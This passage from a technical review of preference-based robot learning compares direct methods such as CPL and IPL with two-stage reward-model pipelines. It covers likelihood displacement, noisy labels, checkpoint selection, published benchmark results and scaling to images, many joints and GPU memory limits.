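DPO on language models has a related problem called likelihood displacement, in which the preferred response becomes less probable during training even though its lead over the rejected one grows. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that a model's average log-likelihood on test data was lower after DPO for both preferred and rejected responses. *ACPO* (2026) tracked implicit rewards during training for models that handle images and text. The preferred response's reward rose briefly, then declined markedly after about 1,000 steps, and the rejected response's reward also fell. According to *Displacement-Resistant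 Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), DPO tends to push both probabilities towards zero.

One possible cause is that examples affect each other. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that a single update on one pair worked as intended but also made similar responses more likely. In a large dataset, a preferred response may lose probability because it resembles one rejected in another comparison. A robot's policy has the same weakness because its network uses the same weights for neighbouring states and similar movements.

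A Gaussian policy can show displacement even with one comparison. Cloning all four actions in the earlier example gives a mean of 0.425. As preference training lowers the mean, the preferred actions become more probable until the mean reaches 0.15, then less probable. Below −0.125, they are less probable than after cloning, although the ordinary loss is still falling. The bias regularizer with $\lambda = 0.5$ stops the mean at −0.4, so it limits displacement but does not prevent it.

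Making a preferred clip's actions less likely isn't always harmful. CPL is supposed to improve on the recordings, and if the preferred clip was mediocre, a better policy may well make its actions less likely. The danger is that the probability goes to actions that nobody recorded or wanted.

There is less direct evidence from robot control than from language models. In *PrefPI*, Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026) applied DPO to diffusion policies, which produce an action by removing noise from random numbers over several steps. The error in this noise removal replaces the log-probability. They found training unstable because the loss could fall when the error on rejected samples increased, instead of when the error on preferred ones decreased. They capped the rejected samples' contribution, clipped large gradients, averaged the network's weights over time and replaced the reference policy after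 every round of data collection. Training became much more stable, but they described the failure without plotting it and changed several things at once.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlowPRO*, warn that training a robot policy with DPO can produce implausible actions far from both the preferred and the rejected one. Their loss includes a cloning term for the preferred action and a penalty that grows as the implicit reward of either action moves away from zero, somewhat like IPL's reward penalty. They report that ablations on a real two-armed robot confirmed that each part contributes.

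To catch displacement, an engineer should plot the log-probabilities of preferred and rejected clips separately, because the difference between them looks normal throughout training. On the robot, displacement will likely appear as exaggerated behavior. If people preferred slower clips, for example, the arm may barely move.

### Wrong labels

Even labels generated by a program can be unreliable. Hejna and colleagues tried several ways of computing the optimal advantages for their MetaWorld labels, including using the critic's values and the trained controller's log-probabilities. These methods are equivalent in theory but gave different results, so the researchers chose the one whose results usually agreed best with the others.

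The CPL loss is sensitive to such errors because the weight $1-P$ in its gradient is largest for the labels to which the policy assigns the lowest probability. Suppose the policy predicts a set of clear comparisons with 98% confidence and one label is wrong. The wrong label then has a weight of 0.98, which is 49 times the weight of each correct one. The Bradley–Terry model allows for errors, but under that model they occur mostly on close pairs.

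Christiano and colleagues assume that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, which would help here. This assumption changes the predicted probability of a label from $P$ to $0.9P+0.05$ and reduces the weight of the wrong label from 0.98 to 0.26. As the policy becomes more certain that a label is wrong, the weight falls towards zero. Adding this to CPL would take one line of code.

Vatsa and colleagues propose a more elaborate correction. They treat each comparison as a test that rules out every policy inconsistent with it, so a single wrong label would rule out the right policy. Their loss therefore requires only that a policy satisfy a sufficient share of the comparisons. If one of three labels may be wrong, for example, satisfying two is enough.

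The method was tested on five simulated tasks in which a program labelled the preferred behaviour and a random share of the labels was then reversed. With 30% of the labels reversed, the robot still passed obstacles on the preferred side in 84% of attempts, compared with 88% when all the labels were correct. On a stacking task, the robot followed the preferred order in 41% of attempts, down from 52%. Ordinary DPO did about as well with correct labels, but its performance fell more as more labels were reversed.

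The comparison with other variants of DPO is less reliable. One variant, SimPO, succeeded in 43% of attempts with correct labels, 10% when 20% of the labels were reversed, and 27% when 30% were reversed. Reversing more labels should not have raised the success rate, so chance probably had a large effect on these results.

The method also needs an estimate of the error rate. In a test with 20% wrong labels, it worked when the estimate matched or slightly exceeded the true rate, but an estimate of 80% made it discard useful comparisons. A laboratory can estimate the rate roughly by showing some pairs twice. If each answer is wrong 10% of the time, independently, the two answers will differ 18% of the time. Answers will also differ when the options in a pair are close, so the clearest pairs are best to repeat. Repeating pairs does not reveal errors that a person makes consistently.

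Wrong labels typically keep the training loss from falling for a while. A large network may then memorise them, and the training loss drops while the loss on comparisons it wasn't trained on rises. The harm to the robot's performance varies. Yang and colleagues found that the effect of noisy labels on their own offline method depended strongly on the task.

### Choosing a checkpoint without a true reward

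Training too long makes all these problems worse, and Hejna and colleagues note that supervised methods such as CPL easily overfit. In their MetaWorld experiments without images, they tested the policy in 25 attempts after every 5,000 updates. They averaged each result over eight neighbouring checkpoints, or 200 attempts, then averaged over several training runs and reported the highest point of the resulting curve. The smoothing was sensible because the best of many small tests overstates a policy's success rate. A policy that succeeded half the time throughout training would still score about 75% on the best of 100 separate tests of 25 attempts each.

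A laboratory with a physical robot can't copy this procedure. One training run of 500,000 updates involves 2,500 test attempts, which would take about 42 hours at a minute each, and someone has to judge whether each attempt succeeded. Hejna and colleagues acknowledge that they report their figures on the assumption that one can stop training before overfitting begins.

A practical substitute is to keep some comparisons out of training and measure how well the policy predicts them. They must be split by recording, because splitting by pair puts the same clips in both sets and makes the measured accuracy too high. Fifty such comparisons give only a coarse estimate. If the policy predicts 80% of them correctly, the standard error is nearly six percentage points. The engineer should therefore also track the average log-probability of recorded actions, which needs no labels and can use every recording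 left out of training. A checkpoint is suspect if it predicts preferences slightly better than an earlier one but gives the recorded actions much lower probability.

These two curves can narrow a hundred checkpoints to perhaps three, which the laboratory can then compare on the robot at low speed. When labels are scarce, at least one of the three should come from early in training. With few comparisons, Yang and colleagues saw performance vary more between runs and decline gradually towards the end of training.

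## Judging the result against a two-stage pipeline

A laboratory choosing between a direct method and a two-stage pipeline wants the one whose controller succeeds more often. Most published comparisons come from simulation, and their results depend heavily on who labelled the clips, how well the researchers tuned the reward model, and when in training they scored the controllers.

### CPL and P-IQL on MetaWorld

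Hejna and colleagues tested CPL on six MetaWorld tasks, using 64-step segments cut from the 250-step episodes of controllers that succeeded about half the time. They derived the regret labels from the value estimates of an expert controller trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), a maximum-entropy algorithm. They also changed the simulator to include the goal's position in the policy's observations, which made the labels more reliable.

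The dense data set contains a ranking of 2,500 segments, which gives a label for about 3.1 million pairs. The sparse set has 20,000 segments and 10,000 comparisons. The table shows success rates in percent from the first version of the paper by Hejna and colleagues, averaged over four training runs. The cloning baseline imitates all the segments and then only the preferred ones. Its column shows results for the dense set.

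| Task | Recordings | Cloning | P-IQL, dense | CPL, dense | P-IQL, sparse | CPL, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking from a bin | 55.6 | 66.9 | 70.6 | 80.0 | 75.0 | 83.2 |
| Pressing a button | 15.6 | 21.6 | 16.2 | 24.5 | 19.5 | 29.8 |
| Opening a door | 54.0 | 63.3 | 69.0 | 80.0 | 79.0 | 77.9 |
| Opening a drawer | 60.1 | 62.6 | 71.1 | 83.6 | 76.2 | 79.1 |
| Sliding a plate | 34.4 | 41.6 | 49.6 | 61.1 | 55.5 | 56.4 |
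| Sweeping into a hole | 42.3 | 51.9 | 60.6 | 70.4 | 73.4 | 81.2 |
| Average | 43.7 | 51.3 | 56.2 | 66.6 | 63.1 | 67.9 |

CPL leads P-IQL by 8 to 13 points on every task with dense comparisons. Its average lead falls to about 5 points with sparse comparisons, and nearly all of that comes from the bin, button and sweeping tasks. Cloning the best tenth of the recorded episodes, ranked by true reward, averages 48%. CPL does better, so it has learned something that imitating good attempts does not provide.

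To obtain the larger lead with human labels, even a judge who never makes a mistake would have to give about 25,000 answers to put 2,500 clips in order. At ten seconds per answer, that is nearly 70 hours of work for one task. The sparse set takes about 28 hours, so its smaller lead is more relevant to a laboratory, but even that set is 20 times as large as the biggest sets of human labels in this field.

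The final version of the paper adds a second two-stage baseline, proximal policy optimization (PPO), which language-model developers have often used with a reward model. PPO learns from new trials, and it needed 3.84 million extra steps, or more than 15,000 additional attempts per task. In total, it used 25 times as much data as CPL in the dense setting and 4 times as much in the sparse one. Hejna and colleagues therefore call the comparison unfair, yet PPO still did not consistently beat CPL. They found PPO very sensitive to the penalty for departing from the cloned policy, despite a lot of tuning. This is evidence against PPO as a remedy, but other online algorithms learn much more from each trial.

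### How the test favours CPL

The labels in this test follow regret, as CPL assumes, so the results don't show how well CPL performs when a judge follows another rule. Hejna and colleagues argue that these labels should help P-IQL rather than handicap it, because its reward network then learns the advantage, and an exact advantage identifies the best action without looking ahead.

But P-IQL ran with a discount factor of 0.99, so its critic summed the learned advantages, including their errors, over roughly the next hundred steps. With a discount factor of 0, the critic would reproduce the learned advantage, and the policy would imitate recorded actions in proportion to it. Running P-IQL this way would show whether CPL gains from dropping the reward network or only from avoiding the long sum. This requires changing one setting and seems the most useful baseline missing from the paper.

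The reward network may also have had too little training on the dense set. If each of its 50,000 updates used the common batch of 96 comparisons, it trained on every sparse comparison about 480 times but on every dense one only 1.5 times. CPL had 300,000 updates after cloning, or about nine passes through the dense set. In a related experiment on the door task, the researchers kept 5,000 segments and raised the number of comparisons per segment from 2 to 16. The reward network's final loss rose from near zero to about 0.16, and they suspect underfitting. They had tuned all the methods with 10,000 comparisons and kept the same settings as the data grew. They reasonably count this sensitivity as a drawback of P-IQL, but part of CPL's lead on the dense set might disappear if the reward network trained longer.

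Each method is scored by the highest value on its smoothed learning curve, which affects the ranking less than it affects the performance a laboratory can expect. Each value is based on around 800 test attempts, so choosing the highest adds perhaps two or three points of luck to both methods' scores. But CPL overfits sooner than P-IQL, so a laboratory that cannot test many checkpoints on its robot will probably fall further short of the published figure with CPL.

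### IPL with 500 to 4,000 comparisons

Hejna and Sadigh compared IPL with their own version of P-IQL on five MetaWorld tasks, using four data set sizes. A program labelled random pairs of segments by the sum of true rewards, the rule both methods assume. Both methods had only the compared segments to learn from. Each cell of the table gives the success rate in percent, first for P-IQL, which uses a reward model, and then for IPL.

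| Task | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing a button | 66.0 / 53.3 | 49.3 / 60.1 | 54.7 / 70.2 | 78.3 / 90.2 |
| Opening a drawer | 65.9 / 62.1 | 87.2 / 78.7 | 89.7 / 89.5 | 94.6 / 96.6 |
| Sweeping into a hole | 33.0 / 34.5 | 46.2 / 48.2 | 63.2 / 58.8 | 70.8 / 65.9 |
| Sliding a plate | 54.6 / 52.9 | 57.2 / 55.8 | 23.9 / 55.4 | 55.2 / 54.9 |
| Assembly | 0.6 / 0.9 | 0.7 / 1.5 | 0.0 / 1.7 | 2.6 / 5.5 |
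| Average | 44.0 / 40.7 | 48.1 / 48.9 | 46.3 / 55.1 | 60.3 / 62.6 |

On average, the reward model is ahead at 500 comparisons, the two methods are level at 1,000, and IPL leads at 2,000 and 4,000. IPL's lead at 2,000 shrinks from 9 points to about 3 without the plate task, where the reward model's success rate is 24% at that size but above 54% at every other. At pressing a button, the reward model is 13 points ahead at 500 comparisons, although the paper says that IPL consistently does better. Both methods almost always fail at assembly, so that task is of little use for comparing them.

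In these figures, IPL if anything needed more comparisons before it caught up, so they do not support the idea that dropping the reward model helps most when labels are scarce. The evidence is thin, because each cell averages five runs and some random sets of pairs were easier to learn from than others.

IPL's results also can't be compared with CPL's. IPL reached 90% on the button-pressing task and CPL reached 30%, but the recordings, labels and simulator settings all differed.

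### Human labels and the trouble with baselines

Hejna and Sadigh used human preference labels to compare IPL with several methods that first fit a reward model and then ran IQL. IPL scored 79.2 on average across eight datasets, four of the hopper and walker and four from Robomimic. Their own reward-model baseline scored 83.7, and Preference Transformer scored 79.2 in figures published earlier by Changyeon Kim and colleagues. IQL with the true reward scored 81.5.

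Hejna and Sadigh report that IPL matches or beats their reward-model baseline on six of the eight datasets, counting scores within 5% of the best as ties. In raw scores, IPL is ahead on two. Its largest loss is on the hopper's medium-expert dataset, where it scored 74.5 against the baseline's 103.0. Without that dataset, IPL averages 79.9 and the baseline 81.0. Hejna and Sadigh call IPL "competitive", which is a fair description.

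They also report that IPL gives more consistent results. The standard deviation between training runs, averaged over the eight sets, is 4.8 points for IPL and 8.2 for the reward-model baseline. They attribute this to IPL having no reward model whose errors could spread to the critic. But the difference comes entirely from the hopper's medium-replay recordings, where the baseline's standard deviation is 35 points. Over the other seven sets, the average is 4.5 for IPL and 4.4 for the baseline. On MetaWorld, IPL's results varied less at three of the four data sizes, but the biggest gap, at 2,000 comparisons, again comes from a few cases where the baseline was very erratic. The reward model sometimes fails badly but is otherwise about as steady as IPL.

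Results on the same hopper set show how much a baseline's score depends on who runs it. The table lists results from the same recordings with human labels, plus one result that uses the true reward.

| Method | Who ran it | Score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model and IQL | Kim and colleagues | 11.6 | 30.3 |
| Reward model and IQL | Hejna and Sadigh | 70.2 | 35.0 |
| Reward model and IQL | Hejna and colleagues | 60.2 | 20.6 |
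| Preference Transformer | Kim and colleagues | 84.5 | 4.1 |
| Preference Transformer | Hejna and colleagues | 78.9 | 10.3 |
| IPL | Hejna and Sadigh | 73.6 | 6.7 |
| CPL with a preference predictor | Hejna and colleagues | 72.4 | 3.1 |
| IQL with the true reward | Kim and colleagues | 83.1 | 15.8 |

The first two rows describe nearly the same method, but their scores differ by 59 points. Hejna and Sadigh attribute the difference to careful tuning of the reward network and data augmentation that trains on random shorter pieces of each segment. Comparing IPL only with the first row would give it a lead of 62 points, but its lead over the second row is only 3. With a standard deviation of 35 over five runs, that lead is too small to show that IPL is better.

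The scoring rules also differ. CPL's score comes from the best stretch of training and IPL's from the end, so the two direct methods look equal in the table only because CPL had the more favorable rule. With early stopping, IPL would have passed Preference Transformer on this set.

Readers should check the baseline's results against those other groups got with it on the same recordings. If a new method beats a reward model by less than the spread between implementations of that reward model, the result is weak evidence that the method is better. The CPL paper does better than most here because it uses the strongest available implementation of P-IQL and reruns Preference Transformer with its original code, though it removes P-IQL's data augmentation because none of the other methods had it.

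### CPL's weak result

CPL's experiments with human preferences covered the hopper and walker datasets and used DPPO's preference predictor to label more data. The table also includes the scores that An and colleagues reported for DPPO.

| Recordings | P-IQL | Preference Transformer | CPL | DPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-replay | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 | 73.2 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 | 107.2 |
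| Walker, medium-replay | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 | 50.9 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 | 108.6 |
| Average | 80.1 | 88.1 | 84.8 | 85.0 |

CPL is well ahead of both baselines on the hopper's medium-expert recordings. On the walker's medium-replay recordings it is 23 points behind P-IQL and 28 behind Preference Transformer, and this one result puts Preference Transformer ahead on average.

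DPPO's scores are evidence against Hejna and colleagues' conjecture that the labels for this set do not follow regret. DPPO does not assume regret, yet it scored almost the same as CPL on all four sets, including this one. For these experiments, Hejna and colleagues used DPPO's code and changed little except the loss and the type of policy. When An and colleagues ran Preference Transformer on the same recordings, it also scored poorly, at 43.3, although two other groups got more than 70 with Preference Transformer.

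All three low scores come from closely related set-ups, so they may share a cause, perhaps the predictor or the way the programs sample the recordings. An and colleagues used only 100 of the 500 labels on this dataset, but Hejna and colleagues report using all 500, so the number of labels is unlikely to fully explain the low scores. Training P-IQL or Preference Transformer in the same code with the same labels would help identify the cause.

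With a few hundred human labels and the same predictor, CPL and DPPO performed almost equally well, even though CPL's loss uses log-probabilities and DPPO's uses distances. The human-label results are therefore weak evidence for the theory behind CPL, since DPPO did about as well without it.

### Tests by other groups

Researchers who propose a new method usually run older ones as baselines. This tests the older methods independently of their inventors, but the researchers have a reason to accept modest baseline scores.

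When Cho and colleagues tested PPL on the published MetaWorld recordings, their CPL baseline came reasonably close to its original scores. They also made their own recordings, using controllers that succeeded about half the time and keeping the steps after each success. On these recordings, P-IQL beat CPL by 12 points with dense comparisons and 18 with sparse ones. Both margins are larger than CPL's original lead over P-IQL.

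This is the most important result for anyone relying on the MetaWorld table. It suggests that P-IQL tolerates long stretches of uninformative behaviour better than CPL. When both clips show an arm resting beside an open drawer, the label is close to random, and CPL changes the policy directly to fit it. P-IQL's reward network can fit the same label with a tiny difference in reward. This explanation is a guess, but a laboratory can easily act on it by trimming idle stretches from its recordings before anyone compares them.

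*PAWS* (2026) tested DPPO on ten MetaWorld tasks, using the CPL paper's changes to the simulator. DPPO's average success rate was about 13% in one setting and 14% in the other. The settings are labeled 50 and 500, apparently for the number of comparisons. DPPO did best at closing a window, succeeding 35% of the time, and inserted a peg 1% of the time. The paper moved these results to an appendix because they were weak compared with those of the other methods.

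If the settings differ in the number of comparisons, ten times as many labels brought almost no improvement. Something else then probably limited performance, such as the settings of the second stage or a distance loss that suits walking better than handling objects. But DPPO also did poorly with the hopper and walker robots in this test, with average returns of 30 to 75. An and colleagues had reported near-expert scores on some recordings of both robots. The recordings differ, so these results do not contradict the original ones, but they suggest that DPPO needs favourable data or careful tuning.

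#### A test with safety limits

Gong and colleagues' PreSa method adds safety labels to CPL (KL). Their comparison of PreSa with its main competitor, two-stage Safe-RLHF, is rare in that people both supplied the labels and judged the results. Safe-RLHF fits one model of reward and another of cost, then trains a policy with a constrained version of Decision Transformer. People first compared driving-simulator clips of cars at an intersection and making a U-turn. Human evaluators then judged other clips, from the trained policies, shown in random order without the method's name.

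Evaluators judged 77% of the CPL policy's drives safe, compared with 63% for the two-stage policy and 85% for PreSa. CPL also did slightly better than the two-stage method at completing the task. CPL had learned from a single overall preference, without the separate safety labels. With 30 drives per method on each task, the gap between 77% and 63% could be partly luck. The blind evaluation still makes this a more convincing test than most, because nobody had to assume a formula for what people want.

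The larger experiments used 10,000 program-labelled pairs for each task, and the direct method's advantage is less clear in them. On average, PreSa stayed within the cost limit in all three groups of tasks, while the two-stage method exceeded it in all three. But PreSa collected less reward in each group. For simulated balls and drones, PreSa had a normalised reward of 0.28 at a cost of 0.29, where the limit is 1. The two-stage policy had a reward of 0.53 at a cost of 1.71. Which method is better depends on how much exceeding the cost limit matters.

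The two-stage method's learned models did not cause all of its failures. When Gong and colleagues gave the same policy-training algorithm the true reward and cost, it got a reward of 0.61 at a cost of 1.00 on these tasks, and it still exceeded the cost limit on another group. A fairer comparison would need a pipeline with a better second stage. The experiments also violated the regret assumption in PreSa's preference loss, because their labels followed the sum of rewards. The researchers justify this by noting that the reward and the optimal advantage lead to the same policy, but the two can still rank a pair of segments differently.

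### What theory predicts

With unlimited labels and perfect optimisation, CPL and IPL should each learn the same policy as a two-stage pipeline that makes the same assumptions. Any difference must therefore come from limited data, networks that cannot represent the solution, or training that stops short of the optimum.

With limited data, learning a reward model can work better when the reward is simpler than the policy. Suppose a robot has to reach an unknown square on a 10-by-10 grid. If the reward model is restricted to a single rewarding square, there are 100 candidates, and seven well-chosen yes-or-no answers are enough to identify the right one. The robot can then use the map to work out the right move from every square. A policy stored as a table, with an independent entry for each square, needs at least one useful answer about each of the 99 squares other than the goal.

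Gokul Swamy and colleagues made this argument for language models in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025). They show that, under ideal conditions, the two routes are equivalent if the reward models and the policies can represent matching sets of behaviour. In practice, two-stage training with fresh samples often works better. The explanation they find best supported is that checking an answer is easier to learn than producing one, so the second stage only has to search among policies optimal for some simple reward. Their experiments fine-tune language models, where new samples take almost no effort to generate.

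The argument applies only partly to robots. In the grid example the robot had a map, but an offline pipeline has only its recordings and cannot plan through places missing from them. The argument also requires the reward network to learn the reward itself. If people judge by regret, as the finding that motivates CPL suggests, the network instead learns the advantage, which has a separate value for each move in each square and is as complicated as the policy. The reward model then loses this benefit. If people judge by partial return, the benefit remains and CPL's model of how they judge is wrong. Which route needs fewer labels therefore depends partly on how people compare clips, which is unresolved.

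A reward model that is too simple can also do harm. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika et al., 2024) compares the statistical error of the two-stage route with that of DPO, for rewards that are weighted sums of features and policies of a matching form. Which route has the lower error depends on the number of comparisons, the number of parameters in the reward and in the policy, and the temperature. When no reward in the chosen family matches the person's, the two-stage route keeps a constant extra error no matter how much data it gets, while DPO's error can still shrink if the temperature is adjusted. Most of the analysis covers single decisions, with an extension to tasks of several steps. A deep network on a robot arm does not fit these assumptions, so the result is better read as a warning about restrictive reward models than as a prediction for MetaWorld.

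DPO has difficulty when outcomes are random. Starting from this problem, Qining Zhang and Lei Ying (2024) describe a method for tasks with many steps and random outcomes in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*.

1. Change the policy's parameters slightly in a random direction.
2. Run the old and the changed policy, and ask people which of the resulting attempts they prefer.
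3. Convert the share of answers into an estimated difference in value.
4. Move the parameters along the random direction if the change helped, and the opposite way if it hurt, by an amount that depends on the estimate.

The method uses no reward model or critic, and the number of updates, trials and human answers it needs provably grows only polynomially with the required accuracy. Of the three, this proof comes closest to a robot's situation. But every update needs new trials and answers, and each round tests only one direction in a space with as many dimensions as the policy has parameters. Even for a network with a few thousand weights, a polynomial number of answers can be far more than a person would give.

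These results don't show whether either route is better for a laboratory with old recordings and 500 human labels. The experiments are a better guide for that case, despite their weaknesses.

### What a separate reward model still offers

Success rates don't measure everything an engineer can do with a reward model after the first controller is finished. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) shows several of these uses on real robot arms. Annotators compare whole attempts on criteria they name in their own words, such as speed or hygiene. A single reward model takes a recording and a criterion and returns a score. The policy learns to reproduce recorded attempts given their scores, and at test time the engineer inputs high scores.

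The method beat the next best by an average of 38 percentage points across four real tasks, with 20 attempts per method on each task. The baselines included no direct methods, so this result is not evidence that a reward model beats CPL or IPL. Much of the gain probably came from the richer labels. In a toast-serving task, 295 pairs of attempts produced more than 1,477 separate judgements.

#### Scoring data that nobody has labelled

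A reward model can score every recording in the store, including those that no person has compared. DPPO's predictor does the same for pairs of segments, and IPL uses unlabelled steps to update its values. The policy in CPL's basic form can also predict a label for any new pair, but training on those predictions adds no information. Drawing each label with the probability that the policy assigns to it makes the average gradient exactly zero, and always taking the more likely label only makes the policy more confident in its existing predictions. This is presumably why CPL used DPPO's predictor once it had only a few hundred labels.

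#### Improving through practice

A robot with a reward model can practise and score its own attempts without a person watching. Direct methods can also learn online, but generally by collecting new comparisons. Trained this way, Cho and colleagues' PPL roughly matched the two-stage method PEBBLE. Hejna and Sadigh report that IPL can be combined with PEBBLE, while Hejna and colleagues left an online version of CPL to future work.

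The saving in human time may be smaller than it appears. As the policy changes, it produces behaviour on which the reward model has no data, and it may exploit the reward model's errors there. Torne and colleagues therefore collected new preferences in every round. While their robot was learning to fold shorts, the annotators first judged whether each fold happened at all, and later judged wrinkles and alignment. A reward model frozen after the first round would have had no data on wrinkles.

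#### Training a different policy

A two-stage pipeline lets an engineer keep the reward model when switching to a larger policy or a different training algorithm. Torne and colleagues used this flexibility to compare two ways of training a policy from the same kind of reward model. In a simulated task of sorting objects into containers, weighted imitation succeeded in 18% of attempts and their own method in 84%. The choice of training method mattered more than most differences between reward models in this field.

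Users of direct methods can keep the comparisons and train the new policy on them. They can also use the old policy's log-probabilities as a reward, but this fails if the drawer now opens the other way. A reward network trained on labels that follow regret would fail in the same way, because it has learned the advantage for the old drawer. The two-stage pipeline can therefore reuse its reward network after such a change only if the first stage recovers the reward.

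#### Finding mistakes before the robot moves

Engineers can plot a reward model's output over a recording and look for errors. Torne and colleagues compared the rewards learned from separate criteria with the reward learned from a single overall preference on a robot's attempt at setting a table. The separate rewards changed when the robot placed a plate or a cup. The single reward had a large spike near the end, when the robot had not completed any major part of the task. An engineer who sees such a spike can collect more labels before training a policy on that reward.

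A CPL user can plot the policy's log-probability at each step, but the curve is harder to read. It rises wherever the policy is precise, whether or not the action matters. With the fixed variance from the MetaWorld experiments, it shows only how far the recorded action is from the policy's output. IPL's implicit reward is closer to what an engineer wants to see, although it keeps changing during training. Users of direct methods will rely more on held-out comparisons and on slow, supervised trials of the policy.

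#### Changing the goal after training

The policy of Torne and colleagues takes the desired scores as an input, so a user can change its behaviour without retraining. In simulation, the same policy placed a nut on the right or left peg, depending on the requested scores. It also worked quickly on the right peg, although all the fast demonstrations had used the left. A basic CPL policy has no such input, and would need separate training for each goal or an extra input specifying the criterion. OPPO's policy does accept a context vector, so in principle a laboratory could search for one context per criterion and leave the policy unchanged, though each criterion would need its own comparisons.

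## Scaling to camera images, many joints and larger policies

Because CPL's loss is purely supervised, Hejna and colleagues expect the method to scale as well as supervised learning, which works with camera images, large datasets and very large networks. They argue that two-stage methods had succeeded mostly on robots with a compact numerical state because reinforcement learning becomes difficult with larger inputs and networks. If they are right, CPL's lead over P-IQL should widen as inputs and networks get larger.

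### Learning from camera images

To test this, Hejna and colleagues rendered their MetaWorld recordings as 64 by 64 pixel images, so the policy received 12,288 colour values instead of a short list of positions. They kept the settings from the experiments without images, but used an image-processing network and shifted each image randomly during training. The table shows the average success rates across the six tasks, in percent, from the first version of their paper.

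| Input and comparisons | P-IQL | CPL | CPL's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical state, dense | 56.2 | 66.6 | 10.4 |
| Images, dense | 61.5 | 64.5 | 3.0 |
| Numerical state, sparse | 63.1 | 67.9 | 4.8 |
| Images, sparse | 64.9 | 65.4 | 0.5 |

CPL lost only about two points when it learned from pixels, so its supervised loss works well with images. But P-IQL improved with images, and CPL's lead nearly disappeared when comparisons were sparse. Each image result averages only three training runs, so a half-point difference means little. With dense comparisons, CPL also benefited somewhat from a loss that used every pair of segments in a batch.

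Hejna and colleagues attribute P-IQL's improvement to the random shifts, which have no equivalent for numerical states. A shifted image shows the same situation, so training on shifted images leads the value network to give nearly identical images nearly identical values. This should matter more for P-IQL, whose critic learns from the value network's output. The explanation is plausible but probably incomplete, because the cloning baseline, which has no value network, also improved moderately with images. Training all the methods on unshifted images would show how much the shifts contribute.

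Whatever the cause, these results show that CPL can match a two-stage pipeline with a much simpler procedure. They don't support the idea that the two-stage pipeline struggles with images of this size.

### Parameters and training time

CPL has a clearer advantage in model size and training time. When learning from images, its policy has 2.1 million parameters, and 200,000 training steps take 10.2 hours on one GPU. P-IQL has 9.6 million parameters and takes 16.5 hours. The difference of about six hours is small compared with the 28 hours or so that a person would need to label the sparse set, but an engineer saves that time again with every setting they try.

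IPL saves much less because it removes only the reward network, which held about a fifth of the parameters in Hejna and Sadigh's experiments. They suggest that an implicit reward becomes more attractive when reward models are very large, as they are for language models. But on a robot with cameras, IPL would still need critics and a value network that can process images.

All these networks are tiny by current standards. Many robotics groups now start from a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Rho and colleagues fine-tuned one called PI0.5 by training 467 million of its parameters, or 13.7% of the total. The model therefore has about 3.4 billion parameters, roughly 1,600 times as many as CPL's image policy. Hejna and colleagues left tests with larger networks to future work.

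### More joints

Hejna and colleagues say that CPL can handle action spaces with many dimensions, but their tasks had only three to six. With more joints, the loss behaves differently because it sums a Gaussian policy's log-densities over joints as well as time steps.

Suppose a policy has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ for every joint, and its squared error on the rejected segment is larger by $\delta$ per joint and step. With $k$ steps, $d$ joints and no discounting, the gap between the log-probabilities is

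$$\frac{k\,d\,\delta}{2\sigma^2}.$$

With 64 steps, a standard deviation of 0.5 and $\delta$ at 0.1, the gap is about 51 for an action with 4 dimensions and 307 for one with 24. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, the policy predicts the label with a probability of 99.4% for 4 dimensions, while for 24 it gives the opposite answer a probability of about 5 in 100 trillion. The logistic function is then saturated, so its output barely changes with the gap and the comparison has almost no effect on training. Training would depend almost entirely on pairs where the policy disagrees with the label, including pairs that are mislabeled.

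More joints don't make a person's answers more reliable, so the engineer should lower $\alpha$. Dividing it by six, to about 0.017, gives the 24-dimensional robot the same prediction as the 4-dimensional one. The engineer can also average over steps and joints. The gap is then 0.2 for any number of joints and any clip length, which gives a probability of 55% at a temperature of 1. For clips of equal length, averaging is the same as choosing a lower temperature, so it doesn't change the theory.

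Irrelevant joints cause a problem that rescaling cannot fix. Suppose that only 4 of the 24 dimensions matter for the task, and each favours the preferred clip by the amount in the example. Each of the other 20 favours one of the two clips at random, by the same amount. The irrelevant dimensions then outweigh the relevant ones in 13% of comparisons and cancel them exactly in another 12%. As a result, training adjusts the movements of idle fingers to fit labels that don't depend on them. A policy that learns a separate variance for each dimension can reduce this effect by allowing wide variation where precision doesn't matter. The policies in the MetaWorld experiments could not do this because their variance was fixed.

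DPPO's straight-line distance grows more slowly. If the errors in all joints are similar, going from 4 to 24 dimensions multiplies it by about 2.4 instead of 6. The slower growth may have contributed to DPPO's strong results with the 24-dimensional Adroit hand, but An and colleagues did not test this.

### Longer segments and GPU memory

Hejna and colleagues list memory use as a limitation of CPL. Updating a network by backpropagation requires storing the intermediate results of its calculations. Behaviour cloning can do this for one image at a time. In CPL, the weight of each update depends on the total scores of both segments, so a straightforward implementation stores the intermediate results for all 128 images in a pair of 64-step segments. P-IQL also processes whole segments, but only while training its reward network, and its critic and policy learn from single steps.

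The memory requirement grows quickly for complete attempts. Wu and colleagues worked with a two-armed robot that has three cameras and receives 50 commands per second. If a policy processed a new image from each camera for every command, a pair of 20-second attempts would contain 6,000 images. They note that methods that compare whole attempts must leave out some states to fit the rest into memory, so the policy learns only part of the preferred attempt.

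An engineer can avoid most of the storage because CPL's gradient is a single weight multiplied by a sum over steps. The program can first compute the weight by scoring both segments without storing intermediate results, then process the steps again in small groups and add up their gradients. The result is exact, provided any dropout switches off the same parts of the network both times. The extra pass typically adds about a third to the computation. Predicting actions in blocks also reduces the number of evaluations. Wu and colleagues' policy outputs 50 commands at once, so it could cover a 20-second attempt in 20 evaluations.

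Memory is a constraint even without long segments. On GPUs with 96 GB each, Wu and colleagues used 16 samples per GPU for behaviour cloning but only 5 for preference training, where each sample was a single state with two actions. The number was probably smaller because preference training evaluates both actions under both the current and the reference policy.

### Policies whose likelihood has no simple formula

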